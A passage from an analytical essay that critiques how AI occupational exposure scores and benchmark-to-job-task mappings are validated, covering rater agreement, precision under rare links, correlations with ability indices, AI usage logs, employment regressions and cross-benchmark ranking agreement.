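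The raters also graded answers they could already see, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. A rater would probably accept "build a music recommendation system" if it were filed under computing, and might also accept it under media. Wang and colleagues use this example to explain why people and the model sometimes disagree, but it also shows how a rater could agree with either answer.

The raters also checked only the categories, judging whether a domain or skill captured the main intent of the benchmark task. They didn't check whether any AI system had completed the task, or whether completing it would show that the system could do the job.

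### A loose mapping made by hand

Links can be just as loose when a person makes them. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigns 452 benchmarks to O*NET's general work activities, then uses those activities to score AI models for 38 areas of banking. One of the activities is "Assisting and Caring for Others", which in O*NET covers personal assistance, medical attention and emotional support. Hudson files 21 benchmark entries under it:

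| Entries under "Assisting and Caring for Others" | Number |
|---|---|
| Versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects | 9 |
| Versions of MMMU, a similar test with images or video | 5 |
| Versions of HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions | 2 |
| Others, including the translation test WMT23 and WMDP | 5 |

WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark designed to measure knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm. Hudson's method compares models in pairs and gives a win to the one with the higher score on a benchmark. A model that knows more about dangerous pathogens can therefore earn a better rating for caring for others, provided at least three recent models have a reported WMDP score.

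Hudson kept the mapping behind this link by hand in configuration files, rather than generating it with a language model or a similarity score, and describes the assignments as the maintainer's judgement. The stated rule is to assign a benchmark by what it mainly measures, rather than by the subject of its questions. Yet Hudson explains one of MMLU's other assignments by saying that its questions span both fields. The same reasoning may have put MMLU under caring, because some of its questions are about medicine.

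The weights don't correct for this. A benchmark gets more weight if it separates the best models, if scores are reported for many models, and if those include recent models. None of these criteria measures how well the benchmark fits the activity, so a popular knowledge test could outweigh HealthBench. The effect is largest in a banking area called "Product Specific Fulfillment", whose score comes entirely from "Assisting and Caring for Others". Hudson calls the mapping a candidate that still needs validation and recommends the scores only for an initial screening of models. That seems right, though leaving out the banking area would be sensible even for screening.

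Hudson and Wang et al. used the same 41 activities but reached very different totals. Hudson found public benchmarks for 24 of them, and Wang et al. found agent benchmarks for 35. Part of the difference is that Wang et al. included benchmarks of social interaction and physical work. But the two studies also disagree about GDPval, a set of professional assignments from OpenAI that both used. Wang et al. link it to 24 activities, while Hudson links the version called gdpval-aa to no more than ten. Wang et al. had GPT-5 map each of GDPval's 220 tasks separately and then combined the results, whereas Hudson mapped the benchmark as a whole. Coverage figures shouldn't be compared between studies that map different units, such as single tasks and whole benchmarks.

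### One rubric, several models

When a language model assigns the categories, the result can also depend heavily on the model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three frontier models the same tasks and the most widely used rubric for rating exposure to AI. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%.

Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* lists the study's four models: the original GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Depending on the model, 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks could be affected. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives the same 14% and 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure, which is a different quantity. The university's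 description is probably correct, because the study's abstract refers to mean exposure.

The university reports that the models' rankings of jobs barely correlate, so a researcher could not reconcile them by rescaling the scores, as would be possible if some models were simply stricter than others. The choice of model also changed the estimated effect of exposure on employment in an analysis of US counties, from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

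These results are about exposure ratings, and links may be more stable. To rate exposure, a model reads one text and must supply its own view of what AI can do. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) objects to this reliance on what the model already believes. To make a link, a model compares two texts it has been given. That question is narrower, but an instruction as loose as "overlaps" still leaves room for interpretation.

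*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapted its rubric so that several models and prompts could be compared. Someone building links can make the same comparison on a sample with little work. Human raters should then check the pairs on which the models disagree and some on which they agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

### Designing a hand check

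A rater should not know which link the method chose. For example, the rater could see a benchmark task alongside five task descriptions, including the method's choice, several close alternatives and one unrelated description. The rater marks every description that fits, or none. If the method's choice is good, raters should mark it. At least two people should do this separately, and at least one of them should know the job.

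It also helps to judge separately whether the two texts in each pair concern the same kind of work and whether doing well on the benchmark task would require most of what the job task requires. A quiz on wound care concerns the same kind of work as dressing wounds, but doing well on it doesn't require most of what dressing wounds requires. Most published checks cover only something like the first of these questions.

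Raw agreement between raters can be misleading because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Septiandri and colleagues reported for their patent matches, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each rater says "link". Two hypothetical samples of 100 pairs show the difference it makes:

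| | Mostly accepted pairs | An even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "link" | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first rater says "link" | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second rater says "link" | 8 | 8 |
| Both say "no link" | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the left-hand sample, the raters do barely better than chance, so figures like the 90.9% in Wang and colleagues' check, which is raw agreement, should be treated with caution. The 57% agreement between exposure ratings may also be only slightly better than chance. If one model rated 14% of tasks as exposed and another rated 51%, they would agree on 49% of tasks by chance, and observed agreement of 57% would give a kappa of only 0.15.

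A random sample will consist mostly of easy pairs, so the check also needs hard ones. Some should share words but describe different work, and others should describe the same work in different words. For example:

| Benchmark task | Job task | Same work? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that schedules hospital appointments | Schedule appointments for patients | No |
| Refuse to explain how to prepare a toxic compound | Prepare chemical compounds for tests | No |
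| Find discrepancies between two payment spreadsheets | Reconcile bank statements with the ledger | Yes |
| Plan a three-city trip within a budget | Make travel arrangements for executives | Yes |

A method that relies on shared words would tend to get all four wrong. Results for the hard pairs should be reported separately, because a method could score 95% on a random sample and still fail on most of the hard pairs. Getting the first pair wrong is a particular risk with agent benchmarks, because many of them involve writing software for people in other jobs.

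### Why most accepted links can be wrong

A method can look very accurate on individual pairs and still produce mostly false links, because true links are rare. The AI Occupational Capability Index has 338 abilities, and comparing each with 19,281 O*NET tasks gives about 6.5 million pairs. Suppose one pair in 1,000 is a true link. Suppose also that a method finds 90% of the true links and wrongly accepts only 1% of the other pairs:

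| | Pairs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True links | 6,517 | 5,865 |
| Other pairs | 6,510,461 | 65,105 |
| Total | 6,516,978 | 70,970 |

Only 5,865 of the 70,970 accepted links, or about 8%, are true, even though the method classifies 99% of all pairs correctly. Overall accuracy is almost useless here because rejecting every pair would be correct 99.9% of the time.

In general, the share of accepted links that are true, called precision, is

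precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of pairs that are true links, r is the share of true links that the method finds, and f is the share of other pairs that it wrongly accepts. To reach 90% precision in this example, f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

A shortlist helps by raising π. Suppose embeddings pick the three closest abilities for each task, and these 57,843 pairs include 80% of the true links. About 9% of the shortlisted pairs are then true. If a language model again finds 90% of those and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, precision rises to 90%. But the false pairs on a shortlist are those most similar to true links, so the model will probably accept more of them. If it accepts 20% of them, precision falls to 31%. The error rate therefore has to be measured on shortlisted pairs, because a rate measured on random pairs would be far too low.

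True links are so rare that a hand check of 200 random pairs would probably find none. Checking 200 accepted links gives a direct estimate of precision but doesn't reveal the true links that the method missed. Those are hard to find by sampling the rejected pairs, because only about one in 10,000 rejected pairs would be a true link in the original example.

A better way to look for missed links is to choose 50 tasks at random and have someone read all 338 abilities for each, without seeing the method's choices. Those 16,900 pairs would contain about 17 true links, too few for a precise estimate but enough to reveal whether the method misses most of them. Choosing the tasks from several kinds of work would make it easier to notice if the misses are concentrated in one kind.

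## Comparing the scores with other indices, AI use and employment

A hand check tests individual links, but most published exposure scores are checked by comparing the finished score with another index, records of AI use, or later changes in employment. None of these comparisons uses measured success on the task as the criterion, so calling a score "validated" overstates what even a good result supports.

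### Other indices

Two exposure scores can agree closely even if neither contains any information about AI. Suppose one ranks occupations by how often their task lists mention documents, and another by how little lifting they involve. Both would put lawyers well above roofers, and across several hundred occupations they would probably correlate strongly because both separate desk work from manual work. Shared data sources also increase agreement. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 of them used O*NET data.

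*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) looks for this problem in three well-known scores across 773 occupations: AIOE, the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and Webb's patent score. AIOE is based on about 2,000 online gig workers' judgments of how AI applications relate to the abilities listed in O*NET. The GPT-4 ratings estimate whether a language model could halve the time a task takes.

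AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings had a correlation of 0.86. But they also had correlations of 0.85 and 0.70 with an index of the cognitive ability a job needs, and of −0.91 and −0.83 with an index of manual ability. If the two scores had nothing in common except their relation to manual ability, we would expect a correlation of (−0.91) × (−0.83), or about 0.76. Most of the 0.86 is therefore what any two measures of "not manual" would produce. Holding manual ability constant leaves a partial correlation of

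(0.86 − 0.755) / √((1 − 0.91²) × (1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.45

The scores do agree on something more, which could be exposure to AI or some other feature of desk work.

Rai concludes that both scores largely reflect the cognitive content of tasks. Both are positively associated with wages, but the association becomes negative when Rai controls for cognitive content. Controlling for how routine the work is makes little difference.

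This is a working paper by a single author, so its conclusions deserve some caution. The correlations seem reliable, since *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.83, between AIOE and a language-model exposure score. It also finds that occupations with higher scores on either measure tend to have better working conditions. The interpretation of the correlations is more debatable. Language models work with text, so even a perfect measure of exposure to them would correlate with cognitive content, and controlling for that content may remove some real exposure. AIOE is also built from O*NET's abilities, which makes a strong correlation with an ability index less surprising.

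Webb's score, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.03 with AIOE, −0.03 with the GPT-4 ratings and 0.13 with cognitive content. The score therefore isn't a disguised measure of desk work, but this doesn't show that it measures AI. Randomly shuffling the AIOE scores among the 773 occupations would also produce a score with almost no correlation with cognitive content, and that score would measure nothing. Rai acknowledges that the validity of Webb's score is "untested". The historical regressions described earlier used Webb's robot and software scores, so they don't test the AI score either.

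These near-zero correlations fit the earlier finding that Webb's AI score shares almost no common factor with newer indices. This may be partly because the patents behind Webb's score end in 2017, while the GPT-4 ratings concern language models. A researcher validating a new index could therefore get a high or low correlation by choosing which older index to compare it with.

A shared method can also produce agreement. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared a decade of scores and found that, on average, one score explained only 11% of the variation in another. The closest pair, at 49%, was Webb's AI and software scores, which use the same word matching on different sets of patents.

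The construct validity check described earlier is more informative if the researcher says beforehand which measures should correlate with the new score and which shouldn't. Putka and colleagues, who are planning a set of AI indices for O*NET, propose to map such relations, which psychologists call a "nomological net". For a text-based score, the researcher could usefully predict that it will still agree with the other index when only office jobs are compared.

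### Records of AI use

Records of AI use have an advantage over another index because they show what people did with AI rather than what someone thought it could do. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) used such records to check exposure ratings for the UK Civil Service. They extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts and had eight language models rate what share of each task current AI could perform. To check the ratings, they embedded the Civil Service tasks and 680 O*NET tasks that people in the UK commonly use Claude for, then scored each Civil Service task by its cosine similarity to the closest of the 680.

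The correlation between this similarity and the average model rating was 0.284 for tasks and 0.386 for vacancies. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, about 8% and 15%. Another way to read a correlation r is to pick two tasks at random and ask how often the one with the higher similarity also has the higher rating. If both measures roughly follow a normal distribution, the answer is

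1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 59% for tasks and 63% for vacancies, compared with 50% for guessing.

Correlations of this size allow statements about large groups, such as that tasks in the top tenth by similarity had ratings 44% higher than those in the bottom tenth. They are too weak for statements about a single task, which could easily have a high similarity and a low rating. The p-values below 0.001 add little, because with 2.7 million independent tasks even a correlation of 0.002 would reach that level. An average vacancy has about ten tasks, and averaging them cancels some of the errors, so the higher correlation for vacancies doesn't show that the matching works better for whole jobs.

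A low correlation also doesn't show which measure is at fault. The text matching may be poor, the models may rate tasks badly, or people may use Claude for things it does badly. Ledingham and colleagues also asked 15 experts to rate 71 tasks with the same instructions the models received. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.894 with the models' average ratings. The sample is small, but the models' ratings clearly agree much better with expert opinion than with text similarity. Expert opinion doesn't measure actual success either, and the experts disagreed with each other a good deal.

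Some records of use already include the ratings that researchers test against them. Anthropic publishes a measure of Claude use called penetration, which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write as

penetration_i = 1[use_i ≥ 100] × 1[β_i ≥ 0.5] × α_i

The first bracket is 1 if task i has at least 100 recorded uses and 0 otherwise. β_i is GPT-4's exposure rating for the task. The factor α_i ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the work over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed has a penetration of 0, however often people use Claude for it.

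This makes GPT-4's ratings look better at predicting use than they are. When a task with positive penetration was compared with a task with none, GPT-4's rating was higher for the task with positive penetration 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among the tasks that passed the filter, the figure was only 54%, barely better than guessing. Most of the apparent success came from tasks whose penetration the filter had set to zero.

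### Who is in the data

Even without such a filter, a platform's users differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured how much this affects conclusions about employment. They define a selection ratio for occupation o on platform p:

ψ_{o,p} = f_p(o) / f(o)

Here f_p(o) is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations and f(o) is its share of US employment. A ratio of 1 means that the platform represents the occupation in proportion to its size. Their February 2026 data for Claude give these ratios for four groups of occupations:

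| Occupations | Share of US employment | Share of consumer conversations | Share of enterprise use | Consumer ratio | Enterprise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

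Yin and Ogut then write the score that a platform gives an occupation as

E_{o,p} = ψ_{o,p} × E_o + η_{o,p} + u_{o,p}

E_o is the occupation's true exposure, defined as the share of its tasks where AI can replace or assist a worker at comparable quality. The term η_{o,p} covers differences in which of their tasks people bring to the platform, and u_{o,p} is random noise. Suppose programmers and cooks both had a true exposure of 0.4. If we ignore η_{o,p} and u_{o,p} and use the consumer ratios for their groups, programmers would score 3.8 and cooks 0.03. Collecting more conversations from the same users would make both scores more precise but would not bring them closer together.

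To see how the choice of exposure score affects research, Yin and Ogut ran the same kind of regression with ten different scores, drawing on 13.1 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024. They tested whether people in more exposed occupations became less likely to be employed in 2023 and 2024, compared with earlier years and with people in less exposed occupations. Three of the scores were versions of a composite that Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory built from GPT-4's ratings and Claude conversation shares. Five came from Claude conversation shares alone, and two from Microsoft's Copilot. Each regression used between 8.6 and 12.3 million of the records because some scores don't cover every occupation.

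For the eight scores without reweighting, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. A researcher using Claude's first consumer release, from December 2024, would report about half the effect found by one using the February 2026 release.

Yin and Ogut also compared consumer and enterprise users of Claude. They put each group's conversation shares into the composite and got these estimates, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

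| Claude data from | Consumer | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 (0.052) | +0.015 (0.058) |
| November 2025 | −0.098 (0.047) | +0.041 (0.047) |
| February 2026 | −0.076 (0.043) | +0.055 (0.044) |

The sign changes in all three releases. Because both groups use the same family of models and Anthropic classifies their conversations the same way, Yin and Ogut attribute the change to the users' occupations.

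The change of sign is weak evidence because none of the enterprise estimates differs significantly from zero. The safest reading is that consumer data suggest a small fall in employment and enterprise data show no clear effect. When Yin and Ogut used the enterprise conversation shares without the composite, the estimates were clearly negative, at −0.144 and −0.152. The sign therefore depends on how the score uses the shares as well as on whether they come from consumer or enterprise conversations.

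Their own formula for the regression coefficient points the same way. With a very large sample, the estimate approaches

βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

where β is the true effect, λ is how much the platform's score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the score's error. As long as both groups' scores rise with true exposure, λ is positive for both and the two estimates should have the same sign. A real reversal would mean that one of the scores falls as true exposure rises, or that something outside the formula is affecting the results.

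The last part of the study corrects for selection by dividing each score by ψ_{o,p}, so that occupations count according to their share of the workforce. This shrank the estimated effect from −0.139 to −0.010 (93%) with the composite, and from −0.191 to −0.110 (42%) with Copilot. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller change with Copilot because the occupational mix of its users is closer to the workforce's. They also reweighted Massenkoff and McCrory's published result that higher exposure goes with slower projected job growth from 2024 to 2034. The difference in growth over the decade shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points.

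Reweighting may introduce a problem of its own, so the reweighted estimates aren't necessarily the correct ones. The most exposed occupations on the reweighted composite are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, which all employ very large numbers of people. The share of a job's tasks that AI can do shouldn't depend on how many people hold the job. Some of the 93% reduction may therefore have come from replacing a measure of platform use with one that partly measures occupation size. Yin and Ogut treat the two composite estimates as the ends of a range for the true effect, assuming that the tasks people bring to a platform bias the result in the same direction as their occupations do. Nobody can check that assumption with current data.

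Text matching adds another error. Yin and Ogut report that Bick and colleagues compared tasks inferred from chats with workers' survey answers. More than 15% of ChatGPT chats matched the task "Edit written materials or documents", but only 1.6% of workers have an occupation that includes it. The correlation between the two measures of use was below 0.4.

### Why use is a poor stand-in for ability

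Selection matters more because use is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. Logs include exploration and partial help, and they omit work that AI does well in other products. For example, a law firm may have an excellent contract-review tool that sends no data to the company whose logs the researcher has. Cost, confidentiality rules and habit also keep people from using systems that would work.

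Penetration scores of zero are especially hard to interpret. Mouchel and colleagues found positive penetration for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match. They caution that a zero may mean AI isn't suited to the task, people have been slow to adopt it, people use another product, or the task is too rare to appear.

Positive use is better evidence, but it shows only that AI helps with some part of a task. Mouchel and colleagues built their own index from seven open-weight models' ratings, which they weighted to fit Claude use. On this index, 24% of the tasks with positive penetration counted as unexposed. Most of these tasks involved some drafting or record-keeping, but their slowest part was something else. For example, Claude might write up a home inspection without shortening the visit.

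A positive correlation with use therefore suggests only that a score has found the kinds of work where people try AI.

### Employment

When AI becomes very good at an occupation's tasks, employment in that occupation can fall, rise or stay the same. This makes employment an ambiguous test of the scores, even though it seems a more serious one because most users of the scores care about jobs.

Employment is likely to fall if AI can replace the worker and customers don't want much more of the product when it gets cheaper. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of self-checkout machines and cashiers. Employment can rise if demand grows enough, as in the optician example, or if the technology makes each worker more valuable, as autopilot does for pilots. It can stay the same if firms haven't adopted the technology or have reorganised the work.

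Reorganisation can move the job loss to a different occupation. *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) gives the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the highly skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that worker some of the less skilled workers' tasks and cuts one of their jobs. AI has led to a job loss, but employment in the exposed occupation hasn't changed. A test for job losses in exposed occupations would count this as a failure of the score.

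Employment can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the deterioration to before the release. An exposure score that predicts these declines may be identifying jobs sensitive to interest rates.

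### Tests with several scores

Since 2025, several researchers have tested more than one exposure score against the same employment data. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used five, including AIOE, the GPT-4 ratings and Webb's patent score, the only one of the five based on comparing texts. With AIOE, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. The other scores gave broadly similar results, though two based on language models' ratings showed a slight relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of about 0.2 and 0.3 points.

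SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from a Stanford research institute, extends the AIOE comparison. By 2026, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 for the least exposed, so the difference between them had almost disappeared. This narrowing could be an early sign of AI's effects or reflect the wider slowdown in hiring. The most exposed workers did not do worse than the least exposed in either period, but for the reasons above, that is weak evidence against the scores.

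Frank and colleagues got more positive results from older data. They used unemployment insurance claims from 2010 to 2020 to estimate unemployment risk, the share of an occupation's workforce that is unemployed. The best single score explained 10.7% of the variation in risk across occupations, states and months, and all the scores together explained 29.8%. Adding all the scores to a model that already included education, skills, state and season raised the explained share from 57.4% to 75.5%. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) cites these figures to argue that policymakers should combine scores instead of relying on one.

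Combining scores may well improve predictions of unemployment, but it doesn't validate the scores as measures of AI. The claims data cover only broad groups of occupations, such as construction or management. The dozen scores differ between these groups, so the model could use them together almost as group labels and learn that construction workers claim benefits more often than managers. In the combined model, higher exposure to language models went with slightly lower unemployment risk, but language models can't have caused this because the data end before ChatGPT existed. In the model without controls, Webb's AI score got a weight of zero, while Webb's robot score got a large positive weight.

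The Civil Service study has a better design for this purpose. Ledingham and colleagues calculated exposure from adverts published before ChatGPT, then followed postings until March 2026 for 949 job types, each a combination of department, profession and grade. Comparing each job type with its own past removes fixed differences between them. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, exposure one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.4% fewer postings than otherwise expected, for a typical job type with three postings a month. The first-year relationship was weak, which would fit slow adoption. Ledingham and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference, since they had no data on where departments used AI.

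This result supports the language models' ratings, but not the text similarity measure in the same study, which Ledingham and colleagues didn't test against job postings. The two measures have a correlation of 0.386, so one could predict recruitment even if the other doesn't. The result for the ratings might also change with different raters. Yin and colleagues found that the estimated effect on individual employment varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated the tasks.

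A stronger test of a text-based score would repeat the regression for years before the technology existed. If the score "predicts" job losses in 2012 as well as in 2025, it probably reflects something other than AI. It would also help to compare exposed jobs at employers that have adopted AI with the same jobs at employers that have not.

### Whether a rough ranking is good enough

Some defenders of exposure scores accept most of these criticisms but argue that a rough guide is better than none. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers the whole story*, for example, argues that without better data, the scores give useful approximations of where AI is having an influence and can help governments decide where to direct support, as long as everyone is clear about the scores' limits.

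The argument has some force because a ranking can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual cases. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.4 with the true share of each occupation's work that AI can do, and a government offers training to the top fifth of occupations on the index. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the true share for the chosen occupations will average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for all occupations. About 27% of the chosen occupations would still be below the mean, which may be acceptable when offering training but not when deciding whether to close a department.

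Rankings also tend to be more stable than totals. Mouchel and colleagues compared their index with GPT-4's ratings while changing how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with extra software or image processing. They then counted US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5:

| Credit for such tasks | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4 ratings | Workers above 0.5, new index | Rank correlation between the two |
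|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million | 0.54 |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million | 0.92 |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million | 0.92 |

Under the GPT-4 ratings, the number of highly exposed workers ranges from 5.5 to 74.1 million, depending on how much credit such tasks get, a choice no data can settle. The ranking of occupations changes much less, unless the credit is zero. But even with a rank correlation above 0.9, some occupations change rank a lot. Court reporters score 0.96 on the GPT-4 ratings and 0.21 on the new index.

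The choice of ranking can also affect which occupations get funding. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund and found that allocating it by a ranking weighted by platform use would send 39% of the money to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking didn't identify as exposed.

The defence works only if the index correlates with what AI can really do, and the 0.4 correlation in the example was an assumption. The index also has to predict better than simpler alternatives. Rai's results suggest that a plain index of cognitive and manual ability would produce much the same ranking as AIOE without using any data about AI. Anyone who proposes a new text-based index could check whether it predicts an independent criterion better than this plain index does, especially among desk jobs. A useful index has to separate lawyers from accountants, which is harder than separating lawyers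 from roofers.

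## Testing whether similar tasks get similar results

Employment and records of AI use are indirect ways to check a link. Benchmark results allow a more direct check. Researchers have run many models on many of the same benchmarks, so they can test whether benchmark tasks with similar texts also get similar results. If they do, that would support linking by text. However, none of the studies below includes a job task from O*NET, and O*NET statements describe the work in much less detail than a set of benchmark questions does.

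### Comparing rankings and comparing tables

"Similar results" usually means that two tasks put the same models in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this by comparing models two at a time:

τ = (number of pairs in the same order − number in the opposite order) / (number of pairs)

Suppose one task ranks four models W, X, Y, Z and another ranks them W, Y, X, Z. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A variant called τ-b adjusts for ties. Other studies use Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It gives 0.8 for the same four models, so τ and Spearman values from different studies aren't directly comparable.

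Twenty-three tasks form 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs. One table can list the text similarity of each pair, and another can list how closely the pair's rankings agree. The correlation between the two tables shows whether tasks with similar texts also tend to have similar rankings.

Each task appears in 22 of the 253 pairs, so the pairs lack the independence that an ordinary significance test assumes. A faulty scoring script for one task could lower 22 values at once. The Mantel permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the task names in one table, so that its rows and columns move together, and recalculating the correlation. This is repeated many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one.

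### What a correlation of 0.516 is worth

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran this test on 10 models and 23 tasks from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions to rating the severity of a software flaw and naming the group behind an attack. They removed boilerplate from the questions, embedded them, averaged the embeddings for each task, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tasks. This similarity had a correlation of 0.516 with how closely the two tasks agreed in ranking the models, measured by Kendall's tau (Mantel test, p < 0.002).

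Squaring 0.516 gives about 0.27, so text similarity accounts for 27% of the variation in ranking agreement. The gain in accuracy is smaller than that suggests. If we predict each pair's agreement from its text similarity instead of guessing the average every time, the typical error shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − 0.516²) ≈ 0.86

or about 14%. If guessing the average were typically wrong by 0.20, using the texts would bring the error down to about 0.17. That is some help in choosing between dozens of possible benchmarks, but very little for judging one particular link.

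Berriche and colleagues warn against treating 27% as precise, because each tau is based on only ten models and the resulting noise may have weakened the correlation. For two tasks with unrelated rankings, a tau based on ten models would typically be off by about 0.25. If, for example, only 70% of the variation in the agreement table were real, the correlation with the real part would be 0.516/√0.7, or about 0.62, and the error would fall by 21%.

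Pairs of tasks from the same benchmark, which make up 38 of the 253 pairs, could also have raised the correlation. Such tasks tend to cover related material and often share a question format. If the format makes their rankings agree, text similarity will appear to predict the agreement even if the content of the questions has no effect. Shuffling the task names freely can't separate the effect of format from that of content, but recomputing the correlation without the 38 pairs would be a simple check.

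### Near-identical tasks that rank models differently

Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ask models to score the severity of software flaws and to identify attackers. A text comparison would readily link the two versions of each task. But Berriche and colleagues report a tau-b between the two versions' model rankings of only 0.29 for severity scoring and 0.24 for identifying attackers. If we ignore ties, the two versions put about 64% and 62% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

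They attribute the weak agreement largely to differences in scoring. For identifying attackers, CTI-Bench has both a strict rule and a lenient one that also credits groups related to the correct one. For example, when the correct answer was "SideCopy", Llama-3.3's answer of "Transparent Tribe" counted as correct only under the lenient rule. Llama-3.3 scored 44% under the strict rule, 70% under the lenient rule, and 0% on AthenaBench's version of the task.

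For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, so lower is better, while AthenaBench converts the error to a percentage where higher is better. This difference alone can't explain a weak agreement, because reading one scale backwards would turn a strong agreement into a strong disagreement. A more likely cause is how the benchmarks find the answer in a response. AthenaBench extracts it only from the last line, while CTI-Bench uses the last valid answer anywhere in the response. When applied to the same responses, the two rules gave different results in 30% of the cases where at least one found an answer.

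Berriche and colleagues also reran the models with the same settings and scoring wherever they could, so the paper's table of scores allows a rough check. Across nine of the ten models, tau-b for identifying attackers rises from 0.28 to 0.57, which supports their scoring explanation. That explanation is less certain for severity, where tau-b falls from 0.54 to 0.42 and the 0.54 doesn't match the 0.29 they report. Chance may also contribute, since CTI-Bench has only 50 questions about attackers, and a score of 40% on that many has a standard error of about 7 points.

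The same reruns provide an even stricter test because they compare each benchmark with itself. The questions are identical, so the text similarity is as high as it can be. Yet the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.73, and it was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. Some of the original settings were plainly broken. In one benchmark, a setting ended each response at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered anything. Qwen3.6's average score was 0% with that setting and 85.9% without it.

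### When almost any benchmark predicts the ranking

In other data, the rankings agree across almost all benchmarks, which makes a link look good for a different reason. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, compared 89 benchmarks using results from 32 models. Most of the benchmarks are subject tests from MMLU or reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

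Text similarity between two benchmarks was mostly 0.1 to 0.4, whether or not they were in the same category. Performance correlations were high for nearly all pairs. The clearest pattern in these correlations followed benchmark family and question format, with multiple-choice tests correlating most strongly with each other. Linking benchmarks by subject would have missed this pattern, because model rankings on MMLU's history questions were closer to those on its chemistry questions than to those on another history benchmark.

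The narrow range of similarity may partly come from the method. Wu and colleagues joined many questions into one long text and cut it off at the embedding model's maximum input length, so the embedding may have covered only the first few questions in each sample. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times, which helps with larger benchmarks, but each embedding still loses detail because it combines several unrelated questions.

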